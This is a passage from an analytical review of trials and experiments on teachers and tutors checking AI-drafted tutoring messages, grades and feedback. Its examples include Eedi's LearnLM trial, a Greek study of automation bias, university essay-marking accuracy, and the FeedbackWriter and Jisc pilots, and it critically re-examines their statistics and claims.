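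Eedi's questions are multiple choice, so the software doesn't have to judge the wording of an answer. Each of the three wrong options corresponds to a known misconception. The conversation that follows a wrong answer is riskier, and in a 2025 trial human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted for these conversations.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which ran for seven weeks with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a pre-written hint after a wrong answer and 74 to get a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and they were told to revise each of LearnLM's drafts until they would be happy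 to send it as their own.

LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. It also included instructions to ask short questions that would lead students to find their own mistake, without giving them the answer. Students had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat.

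A tutor's edit could also affect later messages. Each time LearnLM drafted a reply, it received the whole conversation so far, presumably including the tutor's edits. If a tutor replaced a question with an explanation, the next draft would build on the explanation.

### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) exactly as written. They sent 76.4% either unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, usually to remove an emoji. Eedi gave this second figure as 82.3% in a press release the month before the paper came out, but the paper's figure is the better one to use because its account is fuller. Half of the 926 edits changed 59 characters or more.

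The researchers sorted the edits by their apparent purpose, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for a first pass and people to check the results:

| Purpose | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | The student has the right answer and LearnLM asks for the reasoning. The tutor gives the reasoning instead. |
| Clarity | 33.6% | LearnLM asks what subtracting 0 from 20 means "in this context". The tutor asks how many students are in the class. |
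| Tone | 19.5% | The tutor replaces "Okay" with "Great". |

Pacing came up in all five interviews with tutors. LearnLM kept prompting students to explain themselves after they had understood, and some became frustrated and lost interest. Most edits therefore dealt with how to teach a particular student at a particular moment, and two good tutors could easily disagree about that.

The paper reports factual errors in five drafts, or 0.1% of the total, and no harmful content. In one, LearnLM misstated the highest common factor that a student had given for 6 and 9. In another, it referred to three numbers when there were two.

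The 0.1% error rate is probably too low. After the trial, the LearnLM team asked the supervising tutors to review only the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the review would not have found errors in the other 2,691 messages, which the tutors had approved unchanged. If 1% of those contained a mistake, 27 wrong messages would have reached students. There is no particular reason to think the rate was that high, since the tutors were experienced and the mathematics was simple for them, but a second group of teachers would have to check a random sample of the approved messages to measure it.

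The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. The tutor corrected the highest common factor by changing a 2 to a 3. Because only one character changed, the draft counts among the 76.4% that tutors approved with little or no change.

### Did students learn more?

The researchers compared how students did after each kind of help, adjusting for their earlier performance:

| Outcome | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
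|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on at least one later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat clearly beat the hints on the first two outcomes. The two kinds of chat differed little except on the last outcome, where LearnLM led by 5.5 percentage points (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4). The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better on that outcome.

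Even that may be slightly too confident. The comparison rests on 704 chats, but only 74 students were in the chat group, so many of the results come from the same students. The analysis adjusts for each student's performance before the trial, but it doesn't seem to account for other similarities among results from the same student. The last outcome is a single question answered on the same day, which is weak evidence of what students remembered a month later. Eedi cautions that the trial is not definitive proof.

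The trial also can't show whether the tutors' edits helped, because no group of students received LearnLM's drafts unedited. The 66.2% therefore measures LearnLM and its supervising tutors together. The tutors may have kept students from giving up, or cut short some questions that would have helped them. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, a summary for educators, takes the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable teaching tool on its own, but the trial's design can't support that conclusion.

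Supervising LearnLM did not save tutors much time either. In a small simulation after the trial, with tutors playing the students, supervised chats averaged 5.1 minutes and ordinary ones 3.9. But tutors could handle more supervised chats at once (3.5 against 2.3), so they completed about 41 an hour, compared with 35 without LearnLM.

### Whether the edits trained the model

The LearnLM team does not say whether Google used the tutors' edits to train LearnLM. The platform saved every draft, the tutor's decision and the message the student received. These data would be suitable for training, since the experiments by Misra and colleagues in the previous section start from the same kind of log. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models, but that doesn't show that it used these edits.

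Training on the tutors' edits would carry some risk. About 410 of the 926 edits concerned pacing, and many of those cut the questioning short. All five tutors interviewed praised LearnLM's questions, and three said they had picked up new teaching ideas from it. If the questions are why students did better on the next unit, a model trained on the edits would learn to do less of what worked. The researchers could check by comparing how students did after edited and unedited messages, though tutors probably edited more when a student was already struggling.

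Like the plagiarism warning on Tutoria, some edits relied on information the model didn't have. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, but the prompt contained nothing about earlier chats.

### The trials that followed

In spring 2026, Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial that addresses some of these gaps. It involves 1,525 students at 10 schools, according to Eedi's *Launched*. Under the trial's registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), each student receives the same kind of help throughout, and the main outcome is measured by an independent mathematics test.

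Two of the four groups get an AI tutor. In one, the model receives only the current question, the answer and the likely misconception. In the other, it also receives the student's past performance, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum. Comparing the two should show whether a record of the student improves the tutoring, although according to the registration, the trial has only a 59% chance of detecting a small difference (0.1 standard deviations). A human tutor reviews every message in both groups, so the trial won't show what the reviewing adds. Eedi planned to share the results in summer 2026, but they do not appear to be out yet.

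Other evidence comparing AI and human tutors is mixed. *StudentBench* (2026) found that the two produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study. Its AI tutors ran on just two prompts, one for planning and one for live teaching. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) reports that AI mathematics teaching was largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human teaching. The students and subjects differ, so both results may be right.

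Eedi's next UK trial seems to depend much less on human review of the AI's messages. Goel (2026) registered the trial in *Bridging the Gap*, for 28 schools and a planned 15,000 students in the 2026–27 school year. The AI tutor starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a student asks for help. The registration doesn't mention anyone checking the AI's messages first. If nobody does, tutors will mainly learn of a wrong message when a student notices a problem and asks for help, and a student who has just got the question wrong is poorly placed to notice.

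## Whether teachers correct wrong scores: an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers

Software can learn from a teacher's correction only if the teacher notices the wrong score and changes it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by showing 1,339 Greek teachers an obviously wrong score. On average, the teachers left a large part of the error in place, whether they thought the score came from a colleague or an AI. When the score was too low, they left somewhat more of the error in place if they thought the score came from an AI. For software that learns from corrections, the size of the remaining error probably matters more than this difference, which has had most of the attention.

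### The task

The teachers took an online survey of about seven minutes. They first graded a sample exercise, so that the researchers could see how generously each teacher graded. Then they saw a student's work in their own subject, along with a checklist that marked each of its five parts right or wrong and a score of 5 out of 10.

Each teacher saw one case, with two details that the survey software chose at random. Teachers read that the score of 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system, and the checklist showed either four correct parts, worth 8 points, or one, worth 2. The score was therefore three points too low for some teachers and three points too high for others. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

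The outcome is what Goulas and colleagues call the *grading fairness gap*:

$$\text{gap}=|\text{teacher's mark}-\text{fair mark}|$$

If the work deserves an 8, a teacher who keeps the incorrect score of 5 has a gap of 3, and one who raises it to 7 has a gap of 1. An average gap doesn't distinguish missed errors from overrides that are still wrong, such as the 7.

### What the teachers did

| The score of 5 was | Gap, colleague's score | Gap, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
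|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

If every teacher in the harsh case had either kept the 5 or given the fair 8, these averages would mean that 46% kept a colleague's score and 53% kept the AI's. Some teachers chose other marks, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

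Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22% larger in the harsh case, dividing the adjusted difference by the gap for a colleague's score (0.300/1.384). The raw averages differ by 0.200 points, or about 14%. The adjusted figure compares teachers within the same county and subject, and adjusts for characteristics such as age, education and generosity on the sample exercise. This is a legitimate way to remove chance differences between the groups, but random assignment had already made them similar, so the raw figure deserves some weight too. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 36%, which includes both figures.

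Either way, the AI label lowered the student's mark by 0.2 or 0.3 of a point on a ten-point scale. The other 1.4 points of the gap also appeared when teachers believed a colleague had given the score.

Goulas and colleagues say that teachers corrected the mistakes in the lenient case "equally well", meaning equally well under the two labels. The teachers still ended up nearly two points away from the fair mark, further off than in the harsh case. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that teachers returned the inflated grade to its fair level, but the averages rule that out.

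The gaps may be larger in the lenient case because many teachers dislike giving a 2, rather than because they are worse at spotting generous scores. A reluctance to mark low would bring teachers closer to the fair mark when it is 8 and take them further from it when it is 2.

The finding that the AI label matters only for harsh scores is also less certain than the headlines suggest. The estimate for lenient scores is so imprecise that its interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two cases when they analyse them together. But if the two groups are independent, the published intervals imply a difference of 0.41 with a margin of error of about 0.55, which would not be significant. The combined analysis may be more precise than this rough calculation, but the experiment is worth repeating.

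### Anchoring and automation bias

Two kinds of bias could keep a teacher's mark close to the 5. One is *anchoring*, in which a number that people have already seen pulls their own judgement towards it. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* gives the example of asking people whether the average temperature in Paris is above or below 35°C before they estimate it. It also cites a meta-analysis of 2,131 results that found a large average effect, almost 0.9 standard deviations.

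*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

A 5 from a colleague can anchor a teacher as easily as a 5 from an AI, so anchoring could affect all four groups. Only the difference in how teachers responded to the AI and colleague labels is evidence of automation bias. On that reading, the Greek experiment found a modest automation bias for harsh scores, and the anchoring effect could be much larger.

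The size of the anchoring effect is unclear because no group graded the work without seeing a score. Even without seeing one, some teachers would probably have missed the fair mark, for example because they gave the five parts different weights. Goulas and colleagues say the teachers anchored strongly, and cite clusters of marks at the "benchmark" grade as evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, though, the benchmark is the fair grade, so a cluster there would consist of teachers who graded the work correctly.

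*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a stricter measure of automation bias, which counts how often wrong advice makes someone abandon a correct judgement. The Greek experiment could not use this measure because it requires people to give their own judgement first, and the teachers saw the 5 before giving theirs.

### Which teachers deferred to the AI

In the harsh case, the AI label made a significant difference among teachers under 51 (0.463 points), those with a master's or doctorate (0.442), humanities specialists (0.533) and those who rated their technological literacy highly (0.486). The difference was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower.

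A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ. Some of the intervals overlap, including those for age, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. "Low" technological literacy was also only relative, since the median self-rating was 4 on a scale from −5 to 5.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The subgroup figures can't support this, because they only show how much more of the error each group left in AI scores than in colleagues' scores. A group could have a large difference because it corrected colleagues' scores very well, and still catch as many AI errors as the other groups.

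It is also unclear whether the researchers planned these comparisons in advance. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the experiment's registration, planned for 600 participants in two groups, one for each label. The public entry doesn't mention subgroups or a split between harsh and lenient scores. Its main outcome is how close teachers come to the initial grader's score, not the fair score. Parts of the registration are not public, so the full plan may have included these comparisons.

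### Why a harsh AI might be more convincing

After giving their mark, teachers rated the original grader's ability, responsibility, comprehension, fairness and intent from −5 to 5. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a *mediation analysis*, which splits the effect of the AI label into a part that runs through a rating and a part that doesn't:

$$\text{total effect}=a\times b+c$$

Here *a* is how much the AI label changes the rating, *b* is how much the gap grows with each extra point of the rating, and *c* is the rest of the effect.

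In the harsh case, *a* × *b* was 0.218 for ability and 0.143 for responsibility, and was not significant for the other three ratings. Goulas and colleagues conclude that perceived ability explains about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and each analysis covers only one rating. The shares also look slightly too high, because the researchers divided by 0.300 although the two parts in each analysis add up to about 0.34. Dividing by 0.34 would give 64% and 42%.

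The researchers explain the result by saying that harshness made the AI seem competent, so teachers trusted it. This is plausible, but the paper's results don't fit it neatly. The product *a* × *b* is positive only if *a* and *b* have the same sign. The explanation requires both to be positive, so the AI label must have raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability. But the paper reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, by a smaller margin when the score was harsh. If so, *a* is negative and *b* must be too, which would mean that teachers who thought less of the grader left more of the error uncorrected. The statistical adjustments might reconcile these statements, but the paper doesn't explain how.

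The order of the questions is another problem. The researchers asked for the ratings after the mark so that the questions could not influence it. But a teacher who has just kept a score has a reason to say that whoever gave it was competent, so the rating could be a result of the decision rather than its cause. Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and propose experiments that vary what teachers know about a grader's track record.

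### What teachers said about AI grading

The teachers were unenthusiastic about AI grading. On the same scale from −5 to 5, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on whether they would let it grade, and −1.33 on whether that would be ethical. But 48% used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons.

In Dolan's article, Megalokonomou calls the contrast between teachers' distrust and their behaviour the most surprising finding: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." She is comparing the average attitude with the average behaviour, which doesn't show that the most distrustful teachers checked least. In the lenient case the opposite seems true, because teachers who thought less of the grader left smaller gaps.

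*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on this. In the study, 2,784 US adults checked what they believed were AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and those who favoured it accepted more wrong suggestions. They had reported these attitudes a week before the task, so they could not have adjusted them to justify their answers.

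The Greek teachers' comments also suggest that much of their distrust had little to do with this task. Of the comments that expressed reservations, about three in four concerned moral matters, such as whether an AI would take account of a student's illness or difficult home life. A teacher who doubts that an AI understands a child may still assume that it can count right answers, and so see no reason to check the sum.

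### From one survey question to daily grading

The checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, so the experiment mainly measures reluctance to overrule a score, not how well teachers find errors in an essay or a page of working. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

Some features of real grading would probably lead teachers to miss more errors. In the survey, every teacher had to enter a mark, so keeping the 5 took as much effort as changing it. In grading software, accepting a score may take one click, while overriding it may mean entering a new score and writing a comment. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants corrected fewer errors when they also had to supply the right value, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. A real system is also right most of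 the time, so teachers may get used to approving its scores.

Knowing her students would also help a teacher catch wrong scores, because she may be surprised by a 5 from someone who usually gets an 8. Students would probably dispute some of the harsh scores that teachers leave uncorrected because of the AI label.

An experiment with a less clear-cut task found a much larger effect. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper with an invented report on how much of it an AI had written. The average mark was 73.3 out of 100 when the reported AI content was 7%, and 60.6 when it was 87%. When the report also highlighted four ordinary sentences in red, the averages were 71.9 and 51.6. However, a teacher who believes an AI wrote 87% of a paper has a reason to give it a lower mark for originality.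 The study also didn't test how teachers would respond if a person, rather than a machine, suspected AI use, so it can't show how much of the drop came from trusting a machine.

A hiring experiment in Ghana suggests the opposite. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. Its evaluators graded each application essay from 1 to 5, then saw GPT-4's grade and could revise their own. When their first grade differed from GPT-4's, their final grade still differed in more than 80% of cases. That figure includes cases where evaluators moved part of the way toward GPT-4's grade.

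The evaluators had already committed to a grade before they saw GPT-4's, which may explain much of the contrast with the Greek experiment. GPT-4's grades were also higher on average, and people may find generous grades from an AI easier to ignore.

The evaluators' independence did not make them right, though. The non-profit eventually hired a 73% larger share of applicants when GPT-4's grades alone decided who got an interview than it did under human grading, but the share was not significantly larger when evaluators had GPT-4's help. Asking teachers to mark first would probably keep them from accepting wrong automated scores, but it could also make them ignore correct ones. It would take up most of the time the software is supposed to save, so it might work best on a sample of answers.

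### The follow-up trials

The Greek team has registered two further experiments that would fill some of these gaps. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes the first, which planned to have about 1,500 teachers grade several short pieces of student work. For each piece, teachers see no AI score, an AI score, or an AI score with a one-sentence reason and some context about the task and rubric. Comparing marks given with and without an AI score would show how much the score alone influences teachers. Some AI scores are right and others wrong, so the trial can also test whether an explanation helps teachers tell them apart or just makes every score more persuasive.

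The second trial uses real handwritten student work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned for 3,000 teachers, with a third working alone, a third using an ordinary chatbot and a third using a trained AI assistant. Half of the trained assistants give fair guidance and the other half harsh guidance. The researchers also vary the student's name to see whether AI advice reduces or increases bias in teachers' marks.

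Data collection was due to end in November 2025 for the first trial and July 2026 for the second, but neither appears to have published results. According to their registrations, no teacher in either trial is told that a wrong score came from a colleague, and the second trial has no assistant that is too lenient. The trials therefore won't directly test whether teachers defer to an AI more than to a colleague, or whether they defer to it only when it is harsh.

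## Accuracy, effort and trust when teachers review AI feedback in real courses

The Greek researchers planted an error of known size. In a real course, nobody knows in advance which scores are wrong, so the value of a teacher's review depends first on how often the software makes mistakes.

### How accurate current models are without review

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* tested three models that were current in April 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The Cambridge-led team had them mark 761 psychology essays from three UK universities, using the best of several prompts for each model. It then compared their combined marks, out of 100, with the official ones:

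| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

On average, weighted by the number of essays, the models chose the right class (first, upper second and so on) about 44% of the time. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that accuracy differed between universities because Cambridge's grades were the most bunched and Manchester Metropolitan's the most spread out. That could explain the first column of results but not the last, because a narrow range of grades usually lowers QWK. The type of work may matter more, since all the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams and all the Manchester Metropolitan ones were coursework.

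Every model marked the best essays too low and the worst too high. A second human marker would also tend to give less extreme marks, because an extreme mark is partly luck, so this explains some of the pattern. But the models' marks also had only 47% to 82% of the spread of the examiners' marks. The models agreed with each other much more than with the examiners (QWK above 0.74 for every pair of models), so using one model to check another would miss many of these errors.

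Mathematics exams have clearer answers, but the 22% exact-match rate mentioned earlier was the best result among the models Sapkota and Murshed (2026) tested, which included ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two people graded 171 answers with the same rubric and agreed exactly on about 45%. The exams differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that disagreement between human graders doesn't fully explain the models' low match rate.

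The generous prompt may have made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse at ranking the students. It cut the model's average error on the exam total from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 students, that drop could be chance.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports a much better result. Claude Opus 4.6 graded a handwritten computer graphics exam from April 2026, and on a sample of 20 papers its totals correlated at 0.97 with the human grader's. The average error was 0.85 marks out of 20, mostly in the students' favour. AlGhamdi taught the course and was the only human grader, so these figures show how well the model matched one teacher. The exam also included multiple-choice and short questions, and the model did worst on drawings. Since the same model did much worse on the psychology essays, the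 type of question probably matters at least as much as the choice of model.

Models released since these tests may do better, but a teacher reviewing essay scores from a 2026 model should still expect to change many of them.

### How assistants review a judgement in FeedbackWriter

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes FeedbackWriter, which University of Michigan researchers tested in an introductory economics course from January to April 2025. It ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but how the teaching assistants worked with it is still informative.

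The rubric has about 35 items per essay, each either met or missing. For each one, the software highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the essay meets the item, and drafts a comment. One item requires students to say that almond milk and oat milk are "substitutes in consumption". Suppose a student writes only "substitutes" and the software marks the item as met. An assistant who wants the full term clicks a checkbox, which changes the judgement to "missing" and replaces the suggested praise with a question hinting at what the student left out.

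She can then insert that comment, choose one that instructors wrote in earlier semesters, edit either, or write her own. The comment box starts empty, so students see only what she puts there. But the software fills in the judgement, and keeping it seems to require no action.

The trial involved 354 students and 11 assistants, each responsible for one section of the course. Students drafted and revised two essays. For the first essay, the researchers randomly assigned some assistants to FeedbackWriter and the rest to the same screen without AI suggestions. The two groups swapped for the second essay. All the assistants had the rubric and the comments from earlier semesters.

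### What an 88% acceptance rate can and cannot show

The assistants kept 21,523 of the AI's judgements (88.7%) and changed 2,747 (11.3%). But the paper's average number of changes per essay implies a total of only about 1,990, or 8%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Suppose a teaching assistant reviews 100 of the AI's judgements and changes 11, so the acceptance rate is 89%. The rate would be the same whether the AI was wrong 11 times and she caught every error, or it was wrong 25 times and she missed 14.

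The researchers had an expert judge 60 randomly chosen essays, 30 from each assignment, which took more than 13 hours. GPT-4o agreed with the expert on 84.6% of the 2,100 rubric items, so by the expert's standard it was wrong about 15% of the time. The assistants changed at most 11% of its judgements. Even if every change was correct, at least a quarter of the errors would have remained.

The figures for each essay make it look more likely that assistants checked the AI's judgements only lightly. They flipped about 13% of the judgements on the first essay but only 2% on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to a clearer rubric, which probably helped. Growing complacency is a less likely reason, because the assistants who used FeedbackWriter for the second essay had not used it for the first.

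But the AI's error rates on the two essays must average about 15%. If it was wrong on only 2% of items in the second essay, it was wrong on about 29% in the first, where assistants changed 13%. If it was equally accurate on both, assistants missed most of its errors on the second. Either way, assistants kept many AI judgements that the expert would have changed.

Some of those may be differences of opinion. There was only one expert, and in interviews before the trial, one assistant was satisfied if a student named a solution, while another wanted a full explanation of why it would work.

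The assistants said they made up their own minds before checking the AI's judgement, but the acceptance rate can't confirm this. Their scores were more consistent with each other when they used FeedbackWriter, which could be because they applied the rubric more carefully or because the same AI judgements influenced them all.

Several assistants said the AI tended to be too strict, and they preferred it that way. One explained that if it wrongly approved something, "I might skip over something." Assistants were therefore probably less likely to correct errors in a student's favour. A system trained on these corrections would learn mostly to be less strict, as would one trained on students' complaints.

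Besides a blind check of a random sample of the accepted items, a course has two other ways to separate accurate AI from light checking:

- The software could include some judgements that are known to be wrong, count how many the assistants flip, and fix the rest before students see them.
- The software could hide its judgement on a random set of items. If assistants disagreed with 15% of the hidden judgements but flipped only 11% of the visible ones, seeing the AI's answer would have changed about four verdicts in every hundred.

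The last option takes the least extra work, since the assistants have to judge those items anyway. It shows how much the AI influences them, but not who is right.

### Better revisions for the same amount of work

With FeedbackWriter, students' average rubric score rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the revision. Without it, the average rose from 50% to 67%. After adjusting for first-draft scores and other differences, the researchers estimated FeedbackWriter's advantage at 5 percentage points, with an effect size of 0.50 standard deviations, which they compare to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. Before adjustment, the gains differ by slightly less than 0.4 standard deviations, and the average scores on the revised drafts differ by only two percentage points.

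The bigger problem is that GPT-4o also scored the drafts, using the same procedure as FeedbackWriter. The same model flagged gaps in an essay for the assistants and then scored whether the student's revision had filled them. Where GPT-4o applied the rubric incorrectly, a student could gain points by revising to match its error. The expert's check shows that its scores were roughly right overall, but the paper doesn't report whether students who got AI-assisted comments also did better by the expert's scores.

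Assistants also wrote more comments per first draft with FeedbackWriter, 10.5 against 6.6 on the first essay and 15.1 against 7.5 on the second. The extra comments may explain much of the benefit. A checklist that made assistants go through every rubric item might achieve some of it without AI.

Students did about equally well on a quiz after the revision, whichever kind of feedback they got. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* quotes one of the researchers as saying this kind of AI can "help students learn more effectively". The trial supports that claim for essay revision but not for quiz performance.

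Grading took about as long with FeedbackWriter as without it, although assistants said in interviews that it saved time. They may have been right about the time per comment, since they produced many more comments in the same number of hours.

The assistants' corrections did not improve FeedbackWriter during the course, but the software logged them. The researchers suggest using such logs to fine-tune the AI in future, as the Stanford course did with edited comments. They also suggest rewriting rubric items on which assistants often disagree with the AI, which would require no model training.

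### Whether a teacher and an AI grade better together

The Michigan trial had no group that received AI comments without review, so it can't show how much the assistants added. An older experiment did compare people, AI and the combination. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, had five experienced English teachers and ten student teachers grade 50 essays by Chinese high school students. They graded each essay alone first, then saw the AI's score, confidence and explanation, and could change their own score. This table shows the QWK with the reference scores:

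| Grader | Alone | After seeing the AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced teachers | 0.712 | 0.773 |
| Student teachers | 0.526 | 0.661 |
| AI | 0.730 | |

The experienced teachers scored more accurately with the AI than either they or the AI did alone, but with only five teachers, their improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The student teachers' improvement was statistically significant, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone and would have matched the reference scores better by accepting its score every time.

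The graders also got a second look at every essay, and no group took a second look without the AI's help, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the essays. The AI was a small Llama 3 model that the researchers had trained on essays from the same exams, so it had already learned the standard behind the reference scores. A general chatbot might have helped less.

People seemed to add the most on essays where the AI's scores had low confidence. On these essays, the experienced teachers reached a QWK of 0.681, compared with 0.548 for the AI.

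Later tests don't settle whether the combination is better. In the Ghana hiring study, human evaluators did not clearly benefit from GPT-4's help. Another approach is to divide the answers between people and the AI. AlGhamdi describes a 2025 study by Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica in which GPT-5 graded a calculus exam taken by 342 students at ETH Zürich. GPT-5's scores explained 85% of the variation in the teaching assistants' scores. Strict confidence rules raised that to 95%, but left about 70% of the items for people to grade.

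### What review costs in practice

Jisc, a non-profit that provides digital services to UK universities and colleges, began a year-long pilot of AI marking in 2025. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* reports that 38 institutions took part and names three specialised tools, Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. A person had to oversee any use of AI to mark student work.

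Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop*, published in May 2026, raises concerns that AI feedback could steer markers' judgement and that review could shrink to a quick look before the marker clicks "next". Institutions adopt these tools to save work, and a marker who checks everything thoroughly may save none, so Jisc doesn't put quick reviews down to laziness.

Jisc's preferred solution is dual marking, in which the marker reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback, then uses both to produce a second draft. The marker still has to read everything, so any time saved must come from the writing. Tom Moule, who works on AI at Jisc, suggests in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) that the benefit may be richer feedback for the same effort. That fits what happened in Michigan. But Jisc's interim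 findings describe participants' experience and include no timings or error counts.

One of the tools, Graide, learns from markers. According to Jisc, it looks for patterns linking features of students' work to the comments a marker has already given, and suggests those comments for similar work, without using a large language model. If a marker makes a mistake early on, Graide could therefore suggest it again, and the marker may not notice because it looks like their own judgement.

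Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026) describes Graide differently, as producing marks and feedback from rubrics and example essays, and says ten universities had been trying it since the previous autumn. Neither account gives evidence that Graide's suggestions improved with use. Jisc also says that users' feedback led to improvements in the tools, but this refers to developers changing the product, not to the software learning from corrections.

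### What teachers and students trusted

Trust in an AI grader is different from trust in a teacher who has the final say. A student might distrust the software but be happy with a grade the teacher has checked. Either kind of trust can be higher or lower than the accuracy of the grading justifies.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington State who tried a platform called Colleague AI with their classes. Teachers often praised its comments as a useful first draft but distrusted its scores. One found that the software scored some students out of 20 on a 10-point assessment. Others said it deducted points for things that weren't in the rubric. At least some of the distrust was justified, though the study didn't measure how often the scores were wrong.

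Teachers were also more divided over the comments than the summary suggests. Of the 13 who returned a survey, 57% found the comments clear and useful, while 42% did not, including 18% who called them incorrect or misleading. The researchers weighted the answers so that each teacher counted equally.

The researchers did not speak to students, so the students' reactions come from their teachers. One science teacher asked her students whether AI could grade all their work, and they all said no. They wanted her to see their jokes and emotions, though they liked the idea of using the AI to check their work before handing it in. The teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than her own. In another class, students who got positive comments with a low score asked their teacher whether the score was right.

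These are only a few anecdotes. The researchers labelled just two remarks in all their material as about how students perceived the AI's feedback. The teachers were also volunteers. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same pilot, lists four people from Colleague AI among its authors.

The OpRaise focus groups also suggest that better accuracy alone probably wouldn't satisfy students who want their teacher to read what they wrote. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, yet participants found it hard to tell AI feedback from human feedback of the same length.

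Students' trust in an AI grader can also change when its accuracy doesn't. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) compared two groups of students who used the same grader. The group that got more transparency rated its accuracy higher, at 0.90 on average against 0.59 (p = 0.027). This doesn't show which group's ratings were closer to the grader's actual accuracy.

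The studies measured different kinds of trust:

| Study | Trust in the tool | Trust in the teacher's final decision | Whether trust matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Teachers' surveys and interviews | Only through teachers' accounts of students | Not measured |
| *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* | Interviews with assistants | Not measured | Partly, by comparing acceptance with the expert's check |
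| OpRaise | Focus groups | Discussed in focus groups | Measured accuracy, but not against each person's trust |
| *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* | Students' ratings of accuracy | Not measured | Not shown by the ratings |
| Xiao and colleagues | Graders' ratings | Not measured | Partly, through scores before and after AI advice |
| Jisc | Participants' experience | Not measured | Not measured |

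The Michigan researchers suggest showing assistants how often people keep the AI's judgement on each rubric item, so that they know where to look more closely. This would help assistants trust the AI only as much as its accuracy warrants if they kept judgements only because those judgements were right. On the second essay, the display would have shown about 98% agreement and encouraged assistants to skim, even if far more than 2% of the AI's judgements were wrong. An error rate from a blind check would be safer to show.

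## What happens when the correction is wrong

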